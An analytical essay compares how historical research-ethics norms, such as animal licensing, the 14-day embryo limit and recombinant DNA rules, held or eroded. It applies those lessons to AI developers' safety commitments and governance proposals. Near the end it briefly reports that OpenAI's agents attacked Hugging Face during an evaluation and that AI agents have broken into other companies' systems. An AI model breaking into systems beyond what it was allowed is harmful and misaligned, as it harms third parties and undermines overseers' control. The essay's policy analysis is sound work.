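| Recombinant DNA; commercial biotechnology | Relaxed, mostly with good reason | Mostly good, with known breaches | Lost for many companies, partly regained through city rules and product laws | Local committees kept, national review of trials ended |
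| 14-day limit; longer embryo culture and stem-cell models | Kept in British law, dropped by the field's society | No known breach | Kept for embryos, doubtful for models | Kept |
| Heritable editing; CRISPR | Kept, and made criminal law in China | One team known to have broken it | Wide, with gaps between countries | National laws, no international enforcement |
| AI developers' promises; commercial race after ChatGPT | Several weakened | Mixed | Partial, since some leading companies have no framework | Mostly inside companies, with some state law |

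Rules and committees have lasted much better than the range of research they cover. Websites, bacteriology, commercial gene cloning and embryo models all moved research outside a rule or its main safeguard, usually while the rule's text and the committees did not change.

The observance column deserves the least trust, because officials recorded conduct mainly where they were also enforcing the rule.

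### Techniques, harms and newcomers

A rule that names a harm should work better as techniques change than a rule that names a technique. The British law of 1876 supports this. Its licensing requirement depended on likely pain and still covered bacteriology, while its anaesthesia rule suited surgery and soon failed to cover most experiments. The same inspectors applied both parts of the Act to the same scientists, so the comparison is unusually clean. NIH's draft biosafety policy similarly shifts its focus from technique toward harm by covering natural pathogens as well as engineered ones.

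Naming a harm in a rule did much less to make people follow it. The Nuremberg Code was very general, but American researchers mostly set it aside for two decades. The Common Rule defined an intervention broadly, but it did not bind Facebook.

General wording also has a drawback, which is why Mary Warnock's committee preferred a number of days to a stage of development. Panke and Petersohn (2016) used six illustrative case studies to examine what happens when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders. If the wider context is changing, a precise norm disappears because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in a stable context survives with a narrower scope.

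The stem cell society's 2021 decision fits this well. No reading of "two weeks" would have allowed longer experiments, so the society had to drop the number. Anthropic likewise had to rewrite its promise to pause, whereas nobody has needed to repeal the vague Asilomar principle against cutting corners on safety. xAI's case fits less well, because the company set an exact limit on how often a model could lie and still found a way around it within a week. Overall, precise rules seem easier to lose, but people can at least see when that has happened.

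Whether a rule binds newcomers predicts its reach even better. The British animal and embryo laws apply regardless of who funds the research. The NIH Guidelines and the Common Rule applied mostly to federally funded research, and both lost coverage when companies took up the work. The pattern is partly true by definition, since a rule that exempts companies will cover a smaller share of research as companies do more of it. But the cases also show how much coverage was lost and how rarely newcomers made up for it by complying voluntarily. Genentech and Eli Lilly did voluntarily submit their production plans to NIH's committee, but the city ordinance that biotechnology companies accepted in Cambridge was compulsory.

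Applying a norm to everyone is not enough for it to survive. Most of the people who violated the consent norm before 1972 were insiders, including professors and researchers in the Army and the Public Health Service. Chinese guidelines already prohibited what He Jiankui did.

### Seeing a breach and stopping it

Colleagues have often seen a breach and done nothing. Neisser published his syphilis experiments himself, and Henry Beecher found the 22 questionable studies he described in mainstream medical journals. About 60 people outside He Jiankui's study knew of it or suspected it. The consequences came when newspapers or politicians found out. Visibility therefore helps mainly when people outside the profession can see the breach, and they often can't. The 14-day limit on embryo research is easy to understand because, as Warnock said, anyone can count to 14, but only laboratory staff and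 inspectors can check whether an embryo has been kept longer.

Exposure did little where nobody had the power to act. Facebook's experiment appeared in a journal, and the outcry brought no penalty. The Zurich ethics committee knew about the Reddit study beforehand and gave sensible advice, which the researchers were free to ignore. By contrast, NIH could threaten the grants of the researchers who cloned insulin with an uncertified plasmid, and it did restrict Martin Cline's funding after his unauthorised gene therapy. In both cases NIH had found out what happened and could withhold funding.

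It also matters who decides whether a rule applies. Army researchers avoided the Pentagon's approval process by calling a chemical warfare test a field exercise, and Cornell's board decided that the Facebook study was outside its programme. An outside body might have decided differently.

Nuclear weapons, which are not among the seven cases, fit the same pattern. Vermeer observes that dozens of states could build or acquire them but only ten have, and that effective governance tends to focus on physical assets that someone can monitor. The weapons' expense and the protection some states get from allies could also explain why so few states have them.

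*The Evolution of Norms* makes the stronger claim that a rule has no binding force if breaking it never brings punishment. That is too strict a description of how people behave. Janet Mertz destroyed her tumour-virus DNA although no rule forbade the experiment, and scientists seem to have kept the 1974 moratorium without inspections. Disapproval from a supervisor or a small circle of colleagues might count as punishment, but then the claim becomes very hard to disprove.

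### What obeying costs, and who gains from the rule

Norms have tended to last where following them required little sacrifice. The 14-day limit did not hold researchers back until 2016, and they began asking for a longer one that same year. Genentech could avoid the strictest containment rules for insulin by building the gene from chemicals, which was also safer. Anthropic's promise to pause became more expensive to keep as its business grew, and the company made the promise conditional.

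Having an alternative method does not guarantee that researchers will follow a norm. In 2000, contract laboratories abroad were still growing antibodies in live mice although cell culture worked. The Zurich team could have studied AI persuasion on volunteers but did not. Some people and companies follow a norm even when they lose a lot by doing so. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract by keeping its limits on military use, and Mertz gave up a chance to be the first to clone a gene. The last two examples each concern one company or one person, so neither shows what a whole field would do.

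Several of the norms that lasted had powerful supporters. The British limit on embryo research made IVF easier for scientists to defend politically. Physiologists wanted the 1986 animal law partly to protect themselves against accusations of cruelty. Biogen and its landlords wanted predictable city rules. Biotechnology associations called for a ten-year halt to heritable genome editing, perhaps because a scandal could damage their own treatments. Patients in the 1950s had no comparable ally, at least until hospital lawyers began to worry about lawsuits.

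This factor is easy to find in hindsight, since somebody gains from almost any rule, but research on international norms gives it some independent support. Panke and Petersohn found that the relative strength of challengers and defenders affected the outcome whatever the institutional setting. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found that the challengers' power mattered in two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. In four contemporary cases, including torture and whaling, the perceived fairness of international institutions' procedures mattered instead.

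A powerful supporter may also prefer a milder rule. The Massachusetts biotechnology industry promoted a model ordinance that left decisions to local health boards and avoided public hearings.

### Scandal

Many of the new rules came after scandals. The Prussian directive of 1900 followed the Neisser affair, the German guidelines of 1931 followed the Lübeck vaccine deaths, and the American regulations of 1974 followed news reports of the Tuskegee study. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime after He Jiankui's experiment.

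But the outcry over Facebook in 2014 did not extend the Common Rule to companies, and Chester Southam became president of a cancer research association after a scandal over his experiments. The commitments that followed the 2026 attack on Hugging Face had no announced means of enforcement. Scandal seems to strengthen norms most when an authority already has some power over the people concerned. Prussian officials could instruct the heads of clinics, and American health officials could withhold grants. No agency had similar power over Facebook's research. The Chinese law is a partial exception because it created a new penalty, but the state could already try and imprison He.

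Public alarm can also weaken a norm. *How Norms Die: Torture and Assassination in American Security Policy* (2014) argues that norms restraining state violence take hold best in coherent, fairly insulated professions whose members expect to act consistently over time. But panic and appeals to the public interest can override those professionals, as happened with American torture policy after 2001. The essay makes no claim about other kinds of norm, but Google's executives made a similar appeal when they dropped the pledge on weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

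### How disputes weaken a norm

Seven cases from a few fields are a narrow basis for a theory, so it helps to compare them with research on how states' norms decline. *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (Panke and Petersohn, 2012) studied several norms, including those against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) summarises the 2012 paper as arguing that erosion begins when actors break a norm and nobody punishes them, and that the norm is gone once people no longer describe the new practice as a breach. It also says that the 2012 paper did not investigate that final stage in its own cases.

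The test is useful nonetheless. Scientists condemned He Jiankui within days, so they still regarded what he had done as a violation. Facebook's researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting a data policy, and the journal published that claim. This case is closer to the final stage, although the public reaction showed that many people outside the company still saw a breach.

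Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that the effect of a dispute over a norm depends on what is disputed. Disputes about whether the norm applies to a situation, and what it requires there, are normal because no drafter can foresee every case, and they often make the norm clearer. But if people keep disputing whether they should obey the norm at all, breaches become more common and others stop objecting to them.

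Their example of a useful dispute concerns the responsibility to protect, a principle UN members adopted in 2005. It holds that states must protect their people from genocide and similar crimes, and that other states must act if a state fails to do so. When a cyclone struck Myanmar and its rulers refused foreign help, the French foreign minister said the principle should apply. Other governments disagreed, which made it clearer that the principle generally didn't cover natural disasters. But the example is less reassuring than the paper suggests. The paper also describes how the Security Council had failed to agree on any resolution over Syria, so the principle was not protecting people there, even though hardly anyone disputed its validity.

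The ban on commercial whaling shows how disputes over a norm itself can do more damage than disputes over its exemptions. The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium in 1982, and all commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade. Governments at first argued about the exemptions for science and for indigenous hunters. In the 1990s they began to argue about the ban itself, which its supporters had presented as temporary but kept in place after scientists judged that some whale populations were not endangered. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006.

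Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame the shift on campaigners who refused to compromise and on the lack of any body that could settle disputes about the rules. Bailey (2008), in *Arrested Development*, also points to the ban's ambiguity and the lack of an expert community that supported it. Even so, violations did not become widespread. The two countries' small-scale whaling took 516 minke whales in 2012, and demand for the meat was falling. The ban looks weaker now than it did when Deitelhoff and Zimmermann wrote, because Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in 2019.

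The research-ethics cases suggest a change to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's argument. American doctors rarely said the Nuremberg Code was wrong. They said it was meant for Nazis, which is a dispute about application, and patients went without its protection for two decades. Similarly, xAI said its limit on lying didn't apply to a coding model. Disputes about application are probably harmless only when someone not bound by the norm settles them. This fits Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's point about institutions better than it fits their main distinction, between disputes about a norm's application and disputes about its validity.

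Open disputes about a norm's validity have also done less damage so far than would be expected from the theory. Embryo researchers, for example, campaigned to extend the 14-day limit while apparently obeying it.

### What scientists think their colleagues do

Cristina Bicchieri argues that a norm can fail without any dispute, because people conclude that others have stopped following it. *Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) found signs that many American scientists had reached roughly that conclusion.

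The data come from a 2002 survey of NIH-funded researchers. *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have...* (2007) uses the same survey and describes the sample. The survey went to 4,160 early-career scientists, of whom 1,479 replied, and 3,600 mid-career scientists, of whom 1,768 replied. The adjusted response rates were 43 and 52 percent.

The 3,247 respondents considered principles based on four norms that the sociologist Robert Merton identified in the mid-twentieth century: scientists should share their findings, judge work on its merits, put knowledge before self-interest and accept critical scrutiny. The survey also covered opposing "counternorms" such as secrecy and dogmatism. *Keynote Address* (Olson, 2020) reports that a substantial majority said they endorsed and followed the norms, while an equally substantial majority thought the research community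 routinely did not. On average, respondents saw other scientists' behaviour as closer to the counternorms. Counternormative behaviour was more common in fields that scientists described as competitive, which supports the idea that people follow norms less when doing so requires more sacrifice.

There is evidence both that scientists flatter themselves and that they judge other scientists too harshly. Lerner, reporting on a survey by Brian Martinson's team, writes that 33 percent of scientists admitted to breaking research rules, large or small, in the previous three years. But *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* found that researchers consistently underestimated how many of their colleagues had posted data or code online. Scientists still think well of their profession as a whole. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* (Veldkamp, Hartgerink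 and colleagues, 2016) found that they rated scientists as having considerably more integrity than other highly educated people, a view that is compatible with thinking most scientists fall short of Merton's ideals.

Mistaken pessimism about how others behave could do harm. *Descriptive Social Norms as Underappreciated Sources of Social Control* describes beliefs about what others do as a powerful influence on whether people comply. If so, a scientist who wrongly thinks everybody cuts corners has another reason to do the same.

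Making good behaviour visible may help a norm survive. In 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began to put badges on papers whose authors shared their data, and Olson reports that 80 percent of its articles later carried one. The badges may not account for all of this sharing, because authors who already wanted to share data may have chosen the journal.

Whether newcomers pick up a norm may also depend on their mentors. In the survey, early-career scientists whose mentors had discussed ethics and research with them were less likely to report engaging in problematic behaviour, while those mentored about money and professional survival were more likely to. Formal ethics training was associated with more data-handling problems among early-career scientists, and with fewer problems of other kinds among mid-career ones. These are correlations, and scientists who had already noticed problems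 may have sought out training. But they are consistent with the laboratory experiment in which cooperation spread through contact with people who cooperated.

However, Merton's norms concern honesty and openness, and someone who shares data freely may still mistreat patients or lab animals. All the respondents also had federal funding, so the survey reveals little about companies. Endorsement may also have weakened since then. In a newer survey, *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, only small majorities showed commitment to three of the norms, and a small majority said that researchers should change their interests to get funding.

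### When a technique changes what a value requires

A norm can change without declining. Philosophers of technology describe a hierarchy with broad values at the top, then norms for serving those values, then design requirements that put the norms into practice. A new technique can change what people must do to honour a value without changing the value itself, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls value specification. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms on Designing for Value Change* (Asin-Garcia, Robaey and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to biosafety in companies that use engineered microbes.

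The scientists at Asilomar wanted containment to match the estimated risk, and they expected to revise their estimates as they learned more. Biologists can now build safeguards into the microbe itself, for example to limit its growth or stop it from passing on engineered genes. Asin-Garcia and colleagues interviewed people in biosafety and industrial biotechnology and found that these safeguards have mostly stayed in academic laboratories. Companies already keep their microbes in sealed equipment that satisfies the regulations, so they see an extra barrier as redundant. The researchers fear that firms will design for compliance instead of safety, and conclude that people have to agree on what biosafety requires before practice will change.

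The companies may be right about a well-run sealed tank. The more worrying result of the study is that industry newcomers took over the containment rules from the 1970s, but apparently not the habit of asking whether a safer method had become available.

The idea of specification helps distinguish adaptation from erosion. Britain adapted its anaesthesia rule by replacing it with a duty to weigh an animal's suffering against the expected benefit, which served the same value and suited new kinds of experiment. Percy and Sandholtz would call this modification or replacement. They argue that norms are resilient because they belong to larger structures of norms, and in this case the concern about cruelty outlasted the rule. Treating a website's terms as informed consent was erosion, because the practice kept the name but lost most of the value behind it.

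But a company could describe almost any weakening of a norm as a new specification of safety. It is still better to ask whether anyone learned that the harm was smaller than previously thought, or found another way to prevent it.

### Which factors hold up

Seven factors, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, but there are only seven cases. The cases are also not independent. Paul Berg and David Baltimore helped shape the norms for both recombinant DNA and heritable editing, the rules that did not cover Facebook grew out of the medical consent scandals, and Anthropic modelled its safety levels on biosafety levels. People also remember these norms partly because they lasted. Anyone who scores the factors already knows how each case turned out, and may be tempted to make the scores fit the outcomes.

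The factors also occur together. Britain's rules for embryos and animals bind everyone, and both systems have inspectors and officials who can refuse a licence. Nobody can tell from these two cases which feature contributed most to the norms' survival. Lesch and Zimmermann list a similar range of rival explanations for international norms, from coercion and stigma to legal form, and call for research that combines them.

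Comparisons within a single case are more convincing, because more stays the same:

- The Atomic Energy Commission's written consent rule of 1947 had little effect outside headquarters. Institutions took a similar norm more seriously once their research grants depended on ethical review.
- Contractors abroad still grew antibodies in mice when British laboratories needed exceptional justification to do so.
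- Universities that cloned genes had to follow the NIH Guidelines, while companies using the same technique with their own money did not.

These comparisons support enforceable coverage as a predictor, meaning a rule that binds whoever does the work and an authority that can learn of a breach and stop it. Coverage, visibility and the power to stop work are treated as one factor because each did little without the others. How much people lose by obeying a rule also predicts whether it survives, and the survey's finding about competitive fields supports this. A rule that names a harm is more likely to still apply when techniques change, but no more likely to be obeyed. A powerful beneficiary probably helps, but a proper test would require identifying one in advance. Scandal is the least reliable predictor because its effect depends so much on who already has power over the people involved.

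### Observance without control

None of the seven cases shows a whole field keeping a burdensome norm for years when nobody could enforce it, though several come close enough to consider.

The 1974 moratorium covered a whole field, but it lasted seven months, and the scientists involved knew one another and had no product to sell. Physicians on the metabolic ward that Renée Fox studied in the early 1950s took consent seriously without a regulator requiring it, but they worked on a single ward, and many of their colleagues elsewhere did not take it seriously. Anthropic defended its military limits, but it is a single company, and its customers and employees were watching.

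American embryo research comes closest to a real example of voluntary restraint. No American laboratory is known to have grown a human embryo past day 14, although federal law sets no maximum age and the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the limit from its guidelines in 2021. Some control remains, because the society still expects a specialised committee to review each proposal, and journals can refuse a paper. The laboratories may be restraining themselves, but this will be easier to judge once keeping an embryo alive to day 20 is routine.

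## What the record implies for AI developers' norms

American laboratories have kept to the 14-day limit on growing human embryos at a time when going further was difficult and would have gained them little. AI developers are in almost the opposite position, because the work that makes a model more useful often makes it more dangerous too. If the older cases are a guide, the AI norms that require companies to give up the most will fail first.

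### Four norms and their prospects

The table applies the factors from the older cases to four things leading developers have said they will do. The last column is a judgment about what will happen if nobody adds new enforcement.

| Norm | What triggers it | What it misses | Who would see a breach | Who gains from it | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | A public release | Models a company uses only internally; developers with no safety framework | Staff, and any outside testers the company invites | The developer and its customers | Testing will probably continue but cover less of the danger |
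| Publishing the results | A public release | Unreleased models; results the company leaves out | Anyone can see a missing report, but few can see a missing result | Researchers, regulators and rivals | Reports will probably continue, but may say less |
| Holding back at a danger threshold | The company's own test results | Developers with no threshold | Very few people outside the company | The public, and rivals who carry on | Poor |
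| Refusing certain uses | A use named in the company's terms | Other suppliers; models anyone can download | The customer, and sometimes the company | Staff who object to the use; the company's reputation | Fair for a few narrow uses |

Testing before release will probably last, because companies want to find faults before their customers do. But a rule that applies only at release comes too late for some risks. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Developers could keep testing every model they release while more of the risk comes from models they haven't released, much as British scientists kept anaesthetising animals for surgery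 while most experiments came to involve injections instead.

A watchdog can easily notice when a promised report has not appeared, but it is much harder to notice when a report leaves out a bad result. Companies facing lawsuits have a growing reason to leave such results out. AI companies might be more candid if they could report near misses confidentially, as in NIH's draft biosafety policy, though the public would see less.

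The norm of holding back at a threshold is the least likely to last. A company loses the most by holding back when its model is most capable, and the company itself runs the tests that determine whether it has reached the threshold. Four developers have already weakened their promises to hold back. The pauses of late 2026 show that companies will still stop for a few weeks when they can choose the timing, but a threshold is supposed to take that choice away from them.

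Refusing a use is cheaper, because the company can go on selling to everyone else. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company may keep such a limit even at some cost. But a company can follow its own rule without exception and still prevent very little, because a customer it refuses can try another supplier, as laboratories once could if they wanted antibodies grown in live mice.

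### Rewriting a rule around the harm

Rules that name a harm have coped better with new techniques than rules that name a technique. An invented rule about biological weapons shows what it takes to move from one to the other. Suppose a law says:

*Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer must test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.*

An operation is one arithmetic step, so the total is a rough measure of the computing used to train the model. An inspector could check it from the developer's records. But a developer could train a smaller model to imitate a large one and keep much of its ability while staying under the limit. It could give a small model more time to reason, or connect it to laboratory software. It could also use a large model inside the company without ever releasing it. A developer could do any of this in good faith,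 since a smaller model is also cheaper to run.

A version tied to the harm might say:

*Nobody may give a person or an AI agent access to an AI system that substantially raises the chance of someone making a biological weapon, unless safeguards keep that help out of reach.*

This wording covers small models, models with tools, models that never leave the company, and anyone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards. Its weakness is that "substantially" is open to interpretation. Suppose 80 biology students attempt a harmless task that resembles one step in making a weapon, half with the model and half with only the internet. Eight of the 40 with the model succeed, compared with four of the 40 without it. The success rate has doubled from 10 to 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly minus 5 to plus 25 percentage points. The developer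 can say that the trial found no significant effect, while a critic can say that the result is consistent with the model more than tripling the success rate.

A trial would need about 200 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. By the time it ended, the developer might have a newer model, which is roughly what happened when Anthropic tried to settle the question with a laboratory study.

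An AI rule could recover some of the clarity by following British embryo law, which sets its limit at a number of days or a stage of development, whichever comes first. Courts can count the days, and the limit still covers an embryo that develops early. Similarly, a developer would have to test a system before anyone outside the testing team used it if the system exceeded 10²⁶ operations, scored above a set mark on a biology test, or gave other grounds for concern. Staying below 10²⁶ operations would not by itself exempt a model. Developers would have to test more harmless models, and somebody independent would have to decide the doubtful cases, which are the kind of dispute Mary Warnock wanted to keep out of court.

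In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a trigger for review based on ability. A model counts as "frontier" if it scores highly enough on a set of benchmarks, whatever its size, and other models are exempt. That is better than counting operations, but he also wants to update the benchmarks regularly to keep pace with the field. If the passing mark rises with the best models, a model that needed review in 2026 could be exempt in 2028 and still be just as useful to someone making a weapon. For this kind of harm, the mark should stay fixed at the level where models become dangerous.

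### Where the comparison with biology is weak

Companies joined most of the biological fields after universities had built them and funders had written rules. In AI, companies lead the research and pay for it. Funding conditions did more than anything else to make American researchers follow consent and containment rules, but no funder can threaten AI companies the way NIH threatened universities.

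Governments can still control access to their markets. In November 2026, Australia announced plans for six safety and security duties on frontier AI companies that want to operate there, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*. A regulator could impose significant penalties. The law would resemble Britain's rules on animal experiments, which apply regardless of who funds the work, but the Australian government has not set a date for introducing it.

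AI also moves faster. The Common Rule stayed almost unchanged for 26 years, while Anthropic's original promise to pause lasted 29 months. Slow rule-making would leave AI rules out of date, but a company that can revise its rules quickly can also weaken them quickly. Speed also makes it harder to justify relaxing a rule. NIH's scientists had time to feed altered bacteria to mice before the agency loosened many of its restrictions, but AI developers may replace a model before anyone finishes studying it.

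The concentration of advanced AI in a few firms could help norms survive. Six companies can agree on a norm and watch one another more easily than thousands of laboratories can. But if one of the six leaves an agreement, a large part of the field leaves with it, and the other five have a strong reason to follow. The concentration also may not last, since some developers publish models that anyone can download and adapt.

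### Principles without a profession

AI has no licensed profession, and Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that its ethical principles would therefore achieve little. At least 84 initiatives had published such principles by then, and many of the sets resembled the principles of medical ethics. Medicine, he wrote, has four things that AI development lacks:

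- a common aim, the patient's health, with a duty to put the patient first
- a long professional history that has given content to the idea of a good doctor
- tested ways of turning principles into daily practice
- legal and professional penalties for those who fall short.

A software engineer expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the field's main professional bodies, can keep working, whereas a doctor who loses a licence can't practise. Mittelstadt cites a study that found the association's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis in which having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation had built it into its culture and actively enforced it. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products such as facial recognition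 for the police.

The history of medical research supports Mittelstadt's argument about penalties much more than the rest of his argument. American doctors had licences, an oath and a shared aim in the 1950s, but their researchers still mostly ignored the Nuremberg Code, partly because they were confident that the profession could police itself. Cancer researchers even chose Chester Southam to lead their association after his scandal. Licensing AI developers would help only if the licensing body were willing to take licences away, and licensing would have to cover managers too, because they decide when to release a model. Mittelstadt recognises this problem and wants an ethics of organisations as well as individuals.

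The Dumfries House Principles on AI appeared on 4 December 2026, after a meeting King Charles convened in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents them as a framework for a "human-centred approach" to AI. Reports differ on what the companies have agreed to. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC in listing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, says only that the principles were "drawn up with" companies. Mittelstadt's complaint that signing a code without enforceable duties "costs developers nothing" will apply here too unless someone adds such duties.

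Rob Reich is more hopeful about professional norms. In his 2022 interview with Stanford HAI, he said almost no one could name an AI scientist whose colleagues had cast them out over a model they had built. His example was a model that supposedly predicts from a face whether someone will commit a crime, which he compared to phrenology. He wanted prominent AI scientists to argue for a shared code, and he thought one company's code achieves little unless the whole industry adopts it.

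Shunning works on people who want their colleagues' approval. He Jiankui wanted it, but his colleagues shunned him only after the gene-edited twins were born. An AI engineer who loses standing at conferences may still keep a very well-paid job. AI employees can probably enforce professional norms more effectively by refusing to do certain work, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. Staff objections led Google to pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but the company later dropped the pledge, so this kind of pressure needs to continue.

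Reich and Mittelstadt start from different positions, but both want outside bodies that can hold companies to account. Reich also wants to use norms as far as possible until those bodies exist. A professional code could at least give employees a text to cite when they object, as Shields Warren cited the Nuremberg trial in 1950.

### Asilomar as a model

People who hope AI developers will restrain themselves often point to the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975. Grace (2015) examined the comparison in *The Asilomar Conference*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. She found that both groups faced new dangers that were hard to assess and possibly too severe to learn about by trial and error. She also found two large differences. Leading biologists had organised the response to recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely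 led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, while people worried about AI were mostly preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away.

Both differences have shrunk since Grace wrote, so Asilomar is now a better precedent in these respects. Heads of AI companies and pioneers of the field now warn about the risks, and AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

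Commercial conditions are less favorable to agreement in AI today than they were in recombinant DNA research in 1975. Grace reports Paul Berg's view that publicly funded scientists should work with the public before companies become involved, but in AI companies already are. She also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspected that agreement had been easier in 1975 because the field was small, and that competition would make it harder now.

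Grace is too generous about how industry behaved. She writes that companies were never required to follow the NIH Guidelines but "apparently always did", and attributes this to social pressure. Genentech and Eli Lilly did cooperate voluntarily, but nobody kept a full record of what private laboratories did, and Cetus hoped that its city would not enforce the rules. Anyone who used Grace's account to predict how AI companies will behave would expect too much of them.

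Her report contains two less familiar lessons that may be more useful. The first is that the biologists made their rules with lawsuits in mind. On the last night of the meeting, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, spoke about what could happen to scientists and their institutions if their work hurt anyone. His talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. The second is that even Robert Pollack, who had first objected to the tumour-virus experiment, did not trust people to judge their own experiments. He said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own work had been at stake.

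In the NPR story *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asks whether AI leaders could follow the scientists' example. He describes the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The biologists of 1974 briefly solved that problem, but their field was small and had no products to sell yet, so it isn't clear that the same approach would work for companies with shareholders.

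### When AI systems do the research

Every norm in the older cases depended on people who might refuse, as Janet Mertz did, or object, as Pollack did. In AI, models now write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research. If a few hundred AI agents run an experiment overnight, there may be no junior researcher present to feel uneasy about it. Any restraint would then have to come from the models' training or from controls around them.

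A developer can train a model to decline certain work. The biological cases offer no precedent for this, because a plasmid had no conduct of its own. Companies have begun to write rules addressed to their models. Anthropic has what it calls a constitution for its model, Claude, and *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft from Microsoft meant to guide its models from 2027.

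Training has some advantages over the way people pick up norms. Every copy of a model receives the same training, so no newcomers miss it, and a developer can test the model's behaviour thousands of times before relying on it. But a flaw in the training also affects every copy. A company can also change the norm by retraining the model, without persuading any employees who would rather keep it. The company would then control the model's conduct, but the question of who controls the company would remain open.

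The evidence on whether trained conduct carries over to new situations is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

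That last result resembles what happened to written rules. A model trained on particular cases learned those cases, much as a rule about surgery covered only surgery, while training that explained the reasons generalized further. The resemblance may be superficial, since nobody knows whether a model holds a reason the way a person does.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods can generalize, while Lindsey described how such efforts often turn out. Lindsey's account should count for more in deciding how far to rely on models now, because a norm for AI research has to hold in untested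 situations, where trained conduct is least certain.

Developers should therefore treat a model's good conduct as a potentially valuable addition to outside control. A model that refused to help switch off a safety monitor would be doing what Pollack did, but without a career at stake.

### The proposals compared with the record

Hassabis's plan for a standards body, at least in its final form, comes close to what worked in the older cases. Leading developers would at first voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model from any country would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. The mandatory tests would cover all the leading developers and could stop a release, but testing before release would still miss models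 that companies use internally.

Other company heads want something different. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, while Sam Altman favours an international forum led by the United States. The older cases suggest that Amodei's version is stronger, because it doesn't depend on a voluntary stage later becoming compulsory.

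Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Fortune (2026) describes as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them. The AI body may have no equivalent supervisor. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Nobody has set out what enforcement powers the body would have.

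Without such powers, it would resemble the Zurich ethics committee, whose good advice researchers were free to ignore. It might still be worth having as a first step. The biologists' voluntary moratorium became a condition of NIH grants within two years, but only because NIH was willing to impose that condition.

Outside audits would help with a different weakness, which is that so few people can see a breach. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Amodei has proposed giving such evaluators "employee-like access". Evaluators working inside a company could find problems long before release, just as Britain's inspectors can visit an animal laboratory during experiments. Elon Musk would instead have rival companies, including several Chinese ones, test one another's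 models. Rivals would be motivated to find faults, but they might also go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants measurement standards, a channel for reporting failed checks to outsiders and a duty to fix what the testers find. The older cases support her view. Many people knew about He Jiankui's experiment, for example, but that didn't stop it. An auditor who can report only to the company's management would be in much the same position.

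Clearer antitrust rules would remove an obstacle to collective restraint. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice for sharing test results and incident reports. An agreement to delay products is harder, because rivals could use it to protect their profits, and it would probably need supervision by a government body. Permission to cooperate also doesn't give a company that is ahead a reason to stop.

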